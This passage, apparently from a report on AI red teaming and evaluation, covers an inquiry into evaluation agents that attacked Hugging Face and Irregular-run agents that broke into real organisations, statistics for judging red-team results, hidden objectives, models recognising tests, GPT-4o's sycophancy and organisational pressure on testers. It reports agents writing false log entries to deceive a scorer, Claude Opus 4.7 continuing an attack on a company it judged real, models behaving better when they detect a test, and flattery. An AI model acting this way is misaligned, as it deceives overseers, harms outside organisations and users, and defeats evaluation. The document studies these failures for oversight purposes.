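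The transcripts had serious defects. They gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing. Some activity was missing, partly because the agents' computers had reset. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had created while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The false entries METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. A company can reduce this uncertainty by keeping a second log that the agents cannot access and comparing the two.

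The volume of transcripts was also a problem. There were about 1,300, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR reports that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that deliberate deception could not be ruled out.

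OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry. It defined the dates, agreed seven questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from their report. The questions concerned the models, their instructions and their behaviour. None covered why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, so the public has only the company's version of that decision. METR also says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

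A commenter on the web version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. METR also thinks a thorough inquiry needs much more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what is needed: the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of training data. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth but could not run the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

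The commenter is right that this inquiry was not fully independent, but it told the public far more than Irregular has. OpenAI widened the investigators' access twice after they raised problems with the data, and the final report contains much that a company would rather not publish.

### A right to learn that a test was faulty

A company that pays for an evaluation may never learn that the evaluator later found a fault in the test environment. According to a column in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, most contracts require notice only of incidents in the client's own test, although many clients may share the same environment. The column proposes three additions:

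- The evaluator keeps a dated record of each run, including the version of the environment, its actual internet access, the permitted targets and the safeguards in use.
- If the evaluator discovers a serious fault in an environment the client used, it must tell the client, even if the fault came to light in someone else's test.
- The client can ask the evaluator to check its past runs against the faulty configuration and report which ones it affected.

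Such a right would have helped Irregular's other clients after the incidents, but it would not have prevented the incidents or exposed them sooner, because neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew of the fault until late July. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer. Google may have had no affected runs, but with this right it could have insisted that Irregular tell it whether it did. A client also needs to know whether its results are still valid, since a model with unexpected internet access might have looked up a solution it was supposed to work out.

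Cost is a reasonable objection, though it applies more to full transcripts than to the settings for a run. The settings take up a few lines, and software can save them automatically. Reconstructing them after a fault appears is likely to cost more than saving them, because logs expire and the people who ran the test may not manage the environment. Full transcripts are expensive to store and analyse, and a small evaluator would have to pass the cost on to its clients. It could keep the settings for several years and the transcripts for a shorter agreed period, which should be longer than three months given that Anthropic found incidents from April in late July.

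Evaluators also have to protect their other clients' secrets. The column would let them withhold those clients' information, so a notice could give the affected run numbers, the dates and the control that failed. This may not conceal who else was involved, because few companies develop the most capable models and they could probably guess. An early notice might also reveal a weakness that someone could still exploit, but the evaluator can close the faulty environment before explaining the details.

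A harder problem is who decides whether a fault is serious. The column limits notice to "material" defects, and an evaluator afraid of losing clients or being sued has an incentive to find that a defect was not material. A contract could reduce this discretion by naming faults that always require notice, such as unexpected internet access or contact with a real organisation.

Even then, only buyers would have the right. The organisations that Claude broke into had no contract with Irregular or Anthropic, and Hugging Face was not a party to OpenAI's evaluation. A contract could require the evaluator and its client to warn any outsider within a day of identifying an intrusion, but the outsider might never learn of the clause or be able to enforce it. A law could give victims that right directly. Existing computer misuse laws may already apply, but Irregular and the three developers did not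 answer when The Record asked whether the police had contacted them or any victims were considering legal action.

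## What a clean result or a found failure proves

A single reproduced failure proves that a system can fail in that way. If a tester gets the health insurer's assistant to reveal a stranger's claim, and a colleague repeats the attack with the same result, nobody can still say the assistant never reveals such records. Five hundred refusals would not prove that it never does, because the next attempt might succeed. A clean result, in which testers find no failure, can only put a likely upper limit on how often the failure happens.

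The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that when a red team finds no risks, this does not necessarily mean the risks are low. Testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources. A clean result is still some evidence that risks are low, and it is possible to work out how strong that evidence is.

A found failure does not show how often the failure happens, since the testers may have tried ten times or ten thousand. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much red teaming as an "existence proof", which finds examples of bad behaviour, including unforeseen kinds, without measuring them. An engineer can often start a repair from one good example, but a manager deciding whether to delay a launch also needs to know how many people the fault would affect.

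### What 520 clean attempts are worth

Suppose the insurer expands its red team's scope to include wrong answers about coverage. The testers randomly select 520 questions that members have asked the call centre, ask the assistant each one, and check its answers against the plan. All 520 answers are right.

Let *p* be the share of such questions that the assistant gets wrong. The chance that it gets one question right is 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets all 520 right is (1 − *p*)<sup>520</sup>. By convention, the upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, which here is 0.57 per cent. Any higher rate would produce at least one error in more than 95 per cent of such tests. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of attempts, gives 3/520, or 0.58 per cent.

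If members ask a million coverage questions a year, the clean result is therefore compatible with about 5,800 wrong answers. The true number may be much lower, but 520 attempts are too few to show that.

The limit does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 0.57 per cent. To get that kind of probability, the insurer has to state what it believed before the test and then adjust that belief in light of the result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how much a clean result should change the belief.

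The method compares two hypotheses about the assistant. Either it fails at a higher rate, *p*<sub>1</sub>, or at a lower one, *p*<sub>0</sub>. The chance of *n* clean attempts is (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup> if the higher rate is true and (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup> if the lower one is. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

[(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>

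The insurer multiplies its earlier odds on the higher rate by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 nearly rules out the higher rate.

Suppose the insurer thinks the assistant is equally likely to get 0.1 per cent or 0.05 per cent of coverage questions wrong. The chance that 520 attempts would all come out clean is 59 per cent at the higher rate and 77 per cent at the lower. A clean result therefore reduces the probability of the higher rate only from 50 per cent to about 43.5 per cent. The insurer has learned very little, because a clean result was likely at either rate.

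This is only partly because the two rates are close together. Even if the alternative were an assistant that never made the mistake, the same clean result would leave a 37 per cent probability that the rate was 0.1 per cent.

A clean result is stronger evidence when the fault is common. If the two possible failure rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the ratio is about 0.07, and a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. An assistant that failed on average once in a hundred questions would almost certainly have failed at least once in the same 520-question test.

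Kaur's figures show how quickly the necessary number of attempts grows as a fault becomes rarer:

| True failure rate | Failures per million conversations | Chance that 520 attempts find none | Attempts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 59.4% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 94.9% | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99.5% | about 300,000 |

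The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions. Sets of that size are large enough to test for faults that occur once in a hundred conversations, but much too small for those that occur once in ten thousand. If a fault could have either of two rates, one double the other, and the higher is below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean attempts would not halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one. For faults this rare, Kaur recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger test sets.

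How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. Suppose also that an unsafe system fails twice as often as a safe one, and that the regulator initially thinks the two rates equally likely. It should approve the release only when the odds of the higher rate have fallen to 1 to 100. That takes 915 clean attempts if the higher rate is 1 per cent, 9,204 if 0.1 per cent and 92,097 if 0.01 per cent.

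Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, which is correct but easy to misread. In 520 attempts, the insurer would expect about five failures at a rate of 1 per cent and two or three at 0.5 per cent. Finding only one therefore reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50 per cent to about 13 per cent. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, one failure raises the probability of the higher rate from 50 per cent to about 61 per cent. In both cases the failure proves that the assistant can make the mistake, but whether it points to the higher or the lower rate depends on how many failures the insurer had reason to expect.

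The paper is a preprint from the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company that may benefit if clients come to value skilled attacks over ready-made questions. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and easy to check. But the failure rates are assumptions, because developers publish few estimates of how often their models do harm. Better estimates may change the exact figures, but probably not the distinction between common and rare faults.

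### Independent and representative attempts

All these sums assume that the attempts are independent. If the testers write 52 questions and rephrase each one ten ways, they have 520 attempts, but an assistant that understands the first version of a question will probably understand the other nine. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group of similar questions and ρ measures how closely the answers within a group agree. With groups of ten and a mild correlation of 0.1, the 520 attempts are worth about 274 independent ones. With groups of 25 they are worth about 153, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to roughly 2 per cent. (The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a fuller statistical model for published results.)

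Developers' reports do not always allow a reader to make this correction. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. The company had collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted only the prompts that produced a harmful answer. A reader can estimate from this how many prompts are dangerous, but not how many of the answers users receive are harmful. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one measure of harm for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both failures and attempts.

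The attempts must also resemble real use. The insurer drew its questions from its own call centre, so it has some reason to expect similar ones in the app. A company that relies on a published set of attacks has much less reason to expect this. Kaur compared two popular sets with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found that the prompts within a set resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This does not make the sets useless, because their designers wanted to imitate attackers, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with. But a low failure rate on such a set is little evidence of a low failure rate with ordinary customers unless somebody shows that the two are connected.

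Even the insurer's sample, which comes from call-centre records, leaves out any questions that people would ask an app but not a person on the phone.

### When a skilled attacker finds nothing

A red team does not usually pick its questions at random, so its success rate is a poor guide to how often members will meet a fault. However, a skilled team's failure to find a fault can be far more informative than the results of 520 random questions.

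Kaur handles this by replacing the two failure rates with the probability that the team finds a serious fault if the system is unsafe and the probability that it reports one if the system is acceptable. Suppose these are 90 per cent and 10 per cent. If the team finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.11, which lowers a 50 per cent probability that the system is unsafe to 10 per cent. One clean campaign then gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean random questions would with the failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent.

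Another team might find a serious fault in 90 per cent of unsafe systems but also in 85 per cent of acceptable ones. It is just as good at breaking unsafe systems, but when it finds nothing, the probability that the system is unsafe falls only from 50 to 40 per cent. Five separate clean campaigns by this team would provide slightly less evidence than one by the more discriminating team. A team that broke unsafe and acceptable systems equally often would provide none. To judge a clean result, a company therefore needs to know how often the team finds serious faults in each kind of system, and a team's past success rate gives at best one of those figures.

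It also has to count campaigns rather than messages. A tester who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last answer, has made one attempt, because a mistaken idea at the start could spoil all hundred. A second attempt would need another tester to start without knowing what the first had tried. Kaur thinks people who want to exaggerate a clean result are most likely to do so by counting every message as a separate trial.

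The figures of 90, 85 and 10 per cent are illustrative. A company can estimate how often its testers would find a serious fault by giving them a system with a known one. The insurer could build a copy of the assistant that reads from last year's plan, hand it to several testers without telling them, and count how many notice. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models with known dangerous abilities for comparison, but almost none report how often their tests detect those abilities. It is harder to estimate how often a team would report a serious fault in an acceptable system, because someone first has to establish that the system is acceptable.

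### Comparing attack success rates

Developers and researchers often use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new version is safer than the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the evidence often does not support such claims, because two rates are comparable only if they are meant to measure the same thing and each measures it accurately. They compare the problem to a medical trial, where nobody would conclude that one drug worked better than another because more patients were alive two years after taking the first than three years after taking the second.

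Researchers make a similar mistake when they give one attack more tries than another. If an attack has probability *p* of working on each try, the chance that it works at least once in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. An attack with a 1 per cent chance per try therefore has about a 39 per cent chance of working at least once in 50 tries. The same attack on the same model will have a reported success rate of 1 per cent if the report allows one try per request, and about 39 per cent if it counts a request as successful when any of 50 tries works.

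Chouldechova and colleagues found this defect in a published paper that introduced a new attack. The paper reported that the attack had an 89 per cent success rate against a Meta model, compared with 31 per cent for an established attack. But the new attack got 392 answers from the model for each harmful request, while the older one got only one. With 392 tries, an attack that worked once in a hundred tries would succeed at least once 98 per cent of the time.

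They also tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and put each one, undisguised, to a smaller Meta model 50 times, on a setting that made its answers vary widely. For 83 per cent of the requests, their judge counted at least one of the 50 answers as a success. The earlier study had reported 31 per cent for asking this model each question once, and 88 per cent for the best of its 17 elaborate attacks, most of which succeeded less than 60 per cent of the time. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the elaborate attacks' apparent power may have come from asking repeatedly.

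Both ways of counting are valid. A member who asks the insurer's assistant whether her plan covers a scan will probably ask only once, so the insurer should use the rate for a single try. The rate over 50 tries is more realistic for a fraudster seeking someone else's records, because he can keep trying. A company needs to say which rate it is reporting and use the same one for every system it compares.

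The requests themselves may also be unsuitable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten that the earlier study had classified as political activity forbidden by OpenAI's rules. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, be borderline in seven, and be plainly allowed in two. The adult content category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate for being helpful. Yet the earlier study presented its high rate for political activities as a sign that OpenAI's models were breaking the company's rules.

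The judge, usually another language model, can make one of two equally harmful systems look safer because it makes different mistakes about each. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each give a harmful answer half the time, and a judge that classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. If the judge catches 90 per cent of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30 per cent of its harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful answers will be 60 per cent. If it catches 76 per cent of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its harmless ones, the measured rate will be 46 per cent.

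Something like this has happened with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from another paper in which an attack's success rate, as measured by a judge that followed fixed rules, was 24 per cent against Claude Haiku and 40 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a version of ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet, so the choice of judge changed which model appeared safer.

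A judge's mistakes weaken both clean results and found failures. If the insurer's judge misses one wrong answer in five, 520 clean attempts put the upper limit on real errors at about 0.72 per cent instead of 0.57. If it wrongly flags one correct answer in a hundred, 10,000 answers will produce about a hundred false alarms but, at a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, contain only ten real errors. Someone who knows the plan therefore has to check a flagged answer before it counts as a found failure.

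Even with a perfect judge, comparing two versions of a system takes more attempts than most tests provide. Kaur calculates that a company would need about 3,700 attempts on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect that improvement less than a quarter of the time. A developer that runs it before and after a repair and sees no significant change therefore cannot conclude that the repair failed.

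### Claims about hidden objectives

The claims so far have been about how often a system does something a tester can see. Some laws and company policies also call for evidence that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues while appearing to pursue the one its developer intended. Seth and Sankarapu think tests of behaviour cannot verify this kind of claim, since a model could conceal its objective throughout the test.

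Seth and Sankarapu use "audit gap" to mean the difference between the access to a model needed to produce the required evidence and the access independent evaluators can normally get. Access ranges from seeing only a model's answers, through reading the developer's documents, to examining the model's internal workings. Evaluators mostly see answers, which Seth and Sankarapu accept as enough for some purposes, such as measuring bias. When a company uses tests of behaviour to support a claim that a model has no hidden goals, they call the assurance "fragile", meaning that the claim may be true but the evidence does not show it.

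Kaur's formula gives the same answer. If models with and without a hidden objective always pass the test, the likelihood ratio is 1 however many times anyone runs it, so the clean results are no evidence about whether a model has a hidden objective.

This depends on perfect concealment, and a real model might slip. If a model with a hidden objective revealed it in one test in a hundred, independently each time, 520 clean tests would be strong evidence that it had none. But the slips might well not be independent, because a model that concealed its objective by recognising tests might recognise all 520 for the same reason. The developer would then, in effect, have run one test. Behavioural evidence is therefore of some use against a model that conceals its objective badly and very little use against one that conceals it well, and the developer cannot tell from the clean result which kind it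 has.

Another objection is that nobody demands proof of absence in other fields. Regulators approve aircraft and medical devices based on tests, although no test can rule out every failure. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand fairly well how these products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit what the products can do. An aircraft also cannot perform better because an inspector is on board. Their reply is persuasive for hidden objectives, but much less so for ordinary faults. It does not reduce the value of the insurer's clean result as evidence about wrong answers on coverage.

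They would also like evaluators to look inside the model. One technique they recommend is a probe, a simple program that uses a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. In another, teams searched for a hidden objective that researchers had given a model, and those with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team denied access to its data.

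Researchers can calculate a probe's catch rate only where they already know which answers are deceptive. A probe that works on those answers may miss a kind of deception that nobody has yet produced in a laboratory. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it could replace one fragile assurance with another. In response, they would require several methods of examining a model's internals to agree. If evaluators cannot reproduce the results reliably, they say, governments should demand less ambitious claims from developers. They would change their minds if, for example, evaluators regularly caught hidden objectives before release from a model's behaviour alone.

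The argument about concealment holds, and lawmakers could act on it without waiting for better probes. A law can require a developer to search for hidden objectives and describe the search, instead of requiring it to show that there are none. Developers can meet that requirement, and the search may find a hidden objective. Tests of behaviour cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, but one reproduced instance of the model pursuing such an objective would show that it has one.

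### Can models recognise a test?

To behave well only during tests, a model would have to recognise them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models do this. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which records came from tests.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The top score, for Claude Opus 4.6, means that the model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation about 89 per cent of the time. The newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored higher than the older ones.

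The models were asked directly whether a conversation was real, and might not have raised the question otherwise. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from what a company's customers write. Part of the result also reflects which model wrote the answers, since all the judging models tended to classify conversations involving Claude as real. Li and colleagues corrected for some of this, but the scores from 0.76 to 0.89 are uncorrected.

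Models also remark, unprompted, that they might be in a test, and they may notice one without saying so. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model made such a remark rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, discusses an experiment from the same system card. Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity in Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was in a test, and misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them.

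Other researchers have added or deleted remarks about being tested in what models write to themselves before answering, work reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). One group found that this affected how often a model took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on the answers of several openly available models. The second result suggests that the remarks have little influence on those models' answers, but it is weaker evidence that recognising a test has little influence, because a model could notice a test and adjust its answer without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that open models' ability to detect a test was only weakly connected with any change in behaviour, though it examined the change closely in just one model.

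A model that recognises a test could mislead testers in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences. A failure found in an obviously artificial test would then prove that the model can do the harmful thing, but not that it would do it to a real customer. Developers should be slow to take comfort from this, because during the Irregular evaluations Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the company it was attacking was real and carried on anyway.

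These doubts affect how to read a clean result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed instance. This is substantial evidence that none of the four is inclined to sabotage if a model with that inclination would probably have acted on it in the tests, but much weaker evidence if such a model would have recognised the tests and behaved. Researchers could partly check this with the same kind of planted fault that the insurer could use, by running the tests on a model they have trained to sabotage its work. But that model may be worse at spotting tests, or less inclined to hide, than one that developed the tendency by itself.

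Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real work. Li and colleagues want evaluators to publish a measure of how recognisable each test is along with its results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which presents a method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour, calls recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". Its method includes a measure of the problem but does not remove it.

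*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developer intends, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. The developer and the public learned more from this refusal than they would have from a pass. A developer that receives such a refusal should list the test as inconclusive rather than count it as a clean result.

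## Acting on findings under pressure to release

A red team's finding protects people only if someone acts on it, and the people who can act usually have a launch date to meet. By the time testing ends, the company has paid for development, announced the product and perhaps promised it to customers. A tester who reports a serious fault in the week before launch is asking colleagues to put some of that at risk.

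### From a finding to a decision

Triage, the sorting of findings by urgency, is one step in a six-step process. Each step gives someone a power that could be misused or neglected.

| Step | What happens | Who should hold the power |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Someone repeats the attack on the same version of the system | A tester other than the one who found the fault |
| Rate severity | Someone judges how bad the harm is, how many people it could reach and whether anyone could undo it | A safety or risk officer with no stake in the launch date |
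| Assign an owner | One manager takes charge of the finding, with a deadline | Whoever controls the engineers' time |
| Fix or accept | The owner repairs the fault, or an executive agrees to live with it | The owner for a repair; for acceptance, an executive senior enough to delay the product |
| Retest | Testers repeat the attack with variations and look for new faults | The red team, not the engineers who made the repair |
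| Decide on release | Someone reviews every open finding and lets the product go forward or holds it | An executive, with a safety officer able to hold the release until the board has considered it |

A company can wrongly dismiss a finding even at the most technical step, reproducing it. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every ten attempts on average. An engineer who tries ten times has a 35 per cent chance of never seeing it, and could honestly close the report as "cannot reproduce". The engineer would need 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5 per cent. A company should therefore set the number of attempts in advance, based on the rarest fault it wants to catch.

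Under the health insurer's scope, testers must report every successful attack to the product manager. She would then rate the faults, find people to repair them and advise on the launch, while her performance review depended on launching on time. She might do all of this conscientiously, but nobody could easily tell if she did not. If a safety officer rated severity separately, the product manager would have a second rating to argue against, and the record could include both if they disagreed.

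The last step is the release gate, where a product must meet a stated condition before it can go forward. Several of the laws and company policies that provide for testing also provide for a gate, but they differ in what happens when time runs out. If the product launches unless somebody objects, it can be released just because a finding took too long to reproduce or a manager was on holiday. If somebody must sign off first, delay costs the company money, which gives the people who want the launch a reason to hurry the testing.

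Accepting a risk can be reasonable, because some faults are trivial and some repairs would do more damage than the fault. But the person who accepts the risk should sign for it by name. Otherwise, when a regulator later asks why the company released the product, each committee member may say that someone else decided, which is Bovens's problem of many hands. An executive who has to sign is also more likely to read the finding first.

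Naming the person who accepts a known fault raises objections. A company could get a junior employee to sign and blame them afterwards. Letting only people who could have refused the launch sign would address this. Lawyers may also dislike a document that proves an executive knew of a fault, and managers may respond by keeping doubts out of writing. This objection is harder to answer, though a company that records nothing will also struggle to show that it acted carefully. The name need not be public, as long as the board and any regulator can see it.

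### What red teamers in China described

Few studies show what happens to findings inside companies. The most direct evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming or closely related work. Five were red teamers inside technology companies, three were engineers who red teamed alongside their regular jobs, and two worked for contracted firms. The other seven were a product manager, a risk management expert brought in by a government project, and five university researchers.

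The participants were 26 years old on average, and only two were women. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The researchers found their first participants on social networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to recommend others. Interviews in the main part of the study lasted 46 minutes on average. Several of the paper's totals cover 15 people instead of 17, apparently because they exclude the first two interviews, which the researchers used to refine their questions.

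The paper has no section on its limitations, but a sample like this can show that something happens, not how often. People who recommend one another may share the same complaints, and the researchers heard very little from the managers whom the testers criticised. The five academics had no product to launch, and the accounts of pressure to release come from a handful of people describing their own workplaces. These accounts are useful mainly because they are specific.

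Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four mentioned tests just before its release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive rework and can meet resistance. One contracted tester said that by the fifth day of an exercise, his boss had hinted that they should let the blue team, the defenders, win, because it would avoid "a lot of potential trouble later on".

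The boss may have been protecting a contract, or the tester may have read too much into a hint. But his account resembles that of the contractor whose team attacked a weather system until the client ordered it to stop. The contractor said the defenders could not repair the architectural flaw, so the client had to choose between an expensive redesign and an unsafe product. The client would have had cheaper options if the team had examined the design before anyone built it.

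An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said that early results fell short of Apple's standard for release on the App Store. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. The director could argue with the testers but could not waive Apple's standard, and a release requirement is much harder to get around when another organisation controls it.

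**Testing to the regulator's minimum.** An engineer at an online shopping company said that violations of safety rules were common in the industry and that regulators were unlikely to single her company out. The company would avoid being the least compliant, she said, but "we'll aim to be the second least". She thought the safest company would sacrifice its customers' experience.

The risk expert wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand sensitive terms, which government agencies and internet monitoring firms had compiled. Such a test could miss ruinous advice that contained none of those terms. Ren and colleagues call this pattern "organizational mediocracy", and suggest that companies trying to catch up with the leaders spend scarce computing power on making models more capable.

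This finding may depend on Chinese regulation more than the others do. Not everyone did only the minimum, either. An engineer on an AI therapy product said that when testers showed signs of distress, the team met them in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up.

One researcher said that red teamers who know how engineers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines, and so try attacks that the engineers have already defended against. Ren and colleagues call this inertia. Testers who share the developers' assumptions may find few problems in an unsafe system. The risk expert's manager told his team to use their imaginations and skip attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have dealt with those.

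Knowing the developers also has advantages, because a tester who understands how a model was made can find faults that a stranger would miss. The manager's instruction is harder to defend. Running the old attacks again would have taken little effort and shown whether the engineers had fixed the faults, which is the purpose of a retest.

Differences in rank made all of this worse. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. The gap in seniority is more worrying than the gap in numbers, because repairing a system usually takes more people than finding its faults. A junior tester who rates a fault as severe is telling a senior engineer that his work is unsafe. One tester said his boss had warned the team against being too harsh. Another organisation's entire red team was four part-time interns.

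A junior team can sometimes gain influence by being good at its job. The contracted tester whose boss wanted the defenders to win also described using ChatGPT to produce many variations on pieces of false information, which had been in short supply. His colleagues adopted the method, and the red team eventually led the exercises. But the team gained influence over the testing, which is different from having a say in what the company released.

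Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development and studying the people who will use the product, so that red teamers can say whom a fault would hurt. Early testing should reduce developers' resistance to findings, because they have less finished work to defend. It could also bring testers closer to the developers, so a company that follows this advice would still need some testers who are new to the system.

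### Two kinds of decoupling

Organisational theorists use "decoupling" to mean a gap between what an organisation says it does and what it actually does, or between what it does and what the activity is supposed to achieve. Ren and colleagues take both meanings from work by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell. The distinction helps explain how a company can have a red team, a policy and a full set of reports, and still release an unsafe product.

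When a boss hints that the defenders should win, the company's practice doesn't match its policy, because the testers hold back while the company says that it tests hard. A company that aims to be second least compliant similarly doesn't match its conduct to the rules it claims to follow. An investigator can find such mismatches by comparing the policy with messages, test logs and dates, if the company kept them and has to hand them over.

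With the keyword list, everybody may do exactly what the policy requires, and have the logs to prove it, even though the policy has little to do with most of the harm a chatbot could cause. Red teaming also fails its purpose when red teamers sincerely search in the wrong place. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its procedure will find nothing wrong in either case, so somebody also has to check what happened to users after release.

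Decoupling can happen without anyone being cynical. Ren and colleagues explain that when organisations cannot easily tell whether an activity works, they tend to add structures and reforms around it and put resources into following the process. They also cite research on AI ethics teams that identified three obstacles to putting policies into practice: pressure to launch, a preference for whatever can be measured, and reorganisations that break up working relationships. A decision OpenAI made in April 2025 clearly shows at least the second obstacle.

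### GPT-4o: testers without a veto

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release. Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. OpenAI's own experts, who design the model's behaviour, also tested it informally by talking to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". These checks were not red teaming, which OpenAI kept for the most advanced models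 and risky new features.

Some of these experts said that the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its pre-release checks had no test for it. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company considered withholding the update because of the experts' doubts, but launched it because users had responded well.

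By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was following automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

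The right decision was less obvious at the time. A company that stopped for every vague hunch would rarely release anything, and the experts had not supplied an example that an engineer could reproduce. But the A/B test was a poor reason to overrule them. A sycophantic model pleases its users, so a test of whether users are pleased will tend to make the fault look like an improvement. OpenAI's own explanation supports this. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

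OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a few days and asked the uneasy experts to find conversations that showed what bothered them. The people deciding whether to launch would then have had a finding with a severity rating and an owner, rather than a feeling to weigh against a set of numbers.

The experts could express their doubts but had no power to stop the launch, and outsiders don't know who had that power. OpenAI was unusually candid about the mistake, but its account uses "we" for whoever made the decisions and names nobody. The company promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good, but it did not say whose judgement would count.

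### Shane Jones: a complaint without an owner

OpenAI withdrew its update within days once it accepted that something was wrong. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer asked the company to withdraw a product, and it refused.

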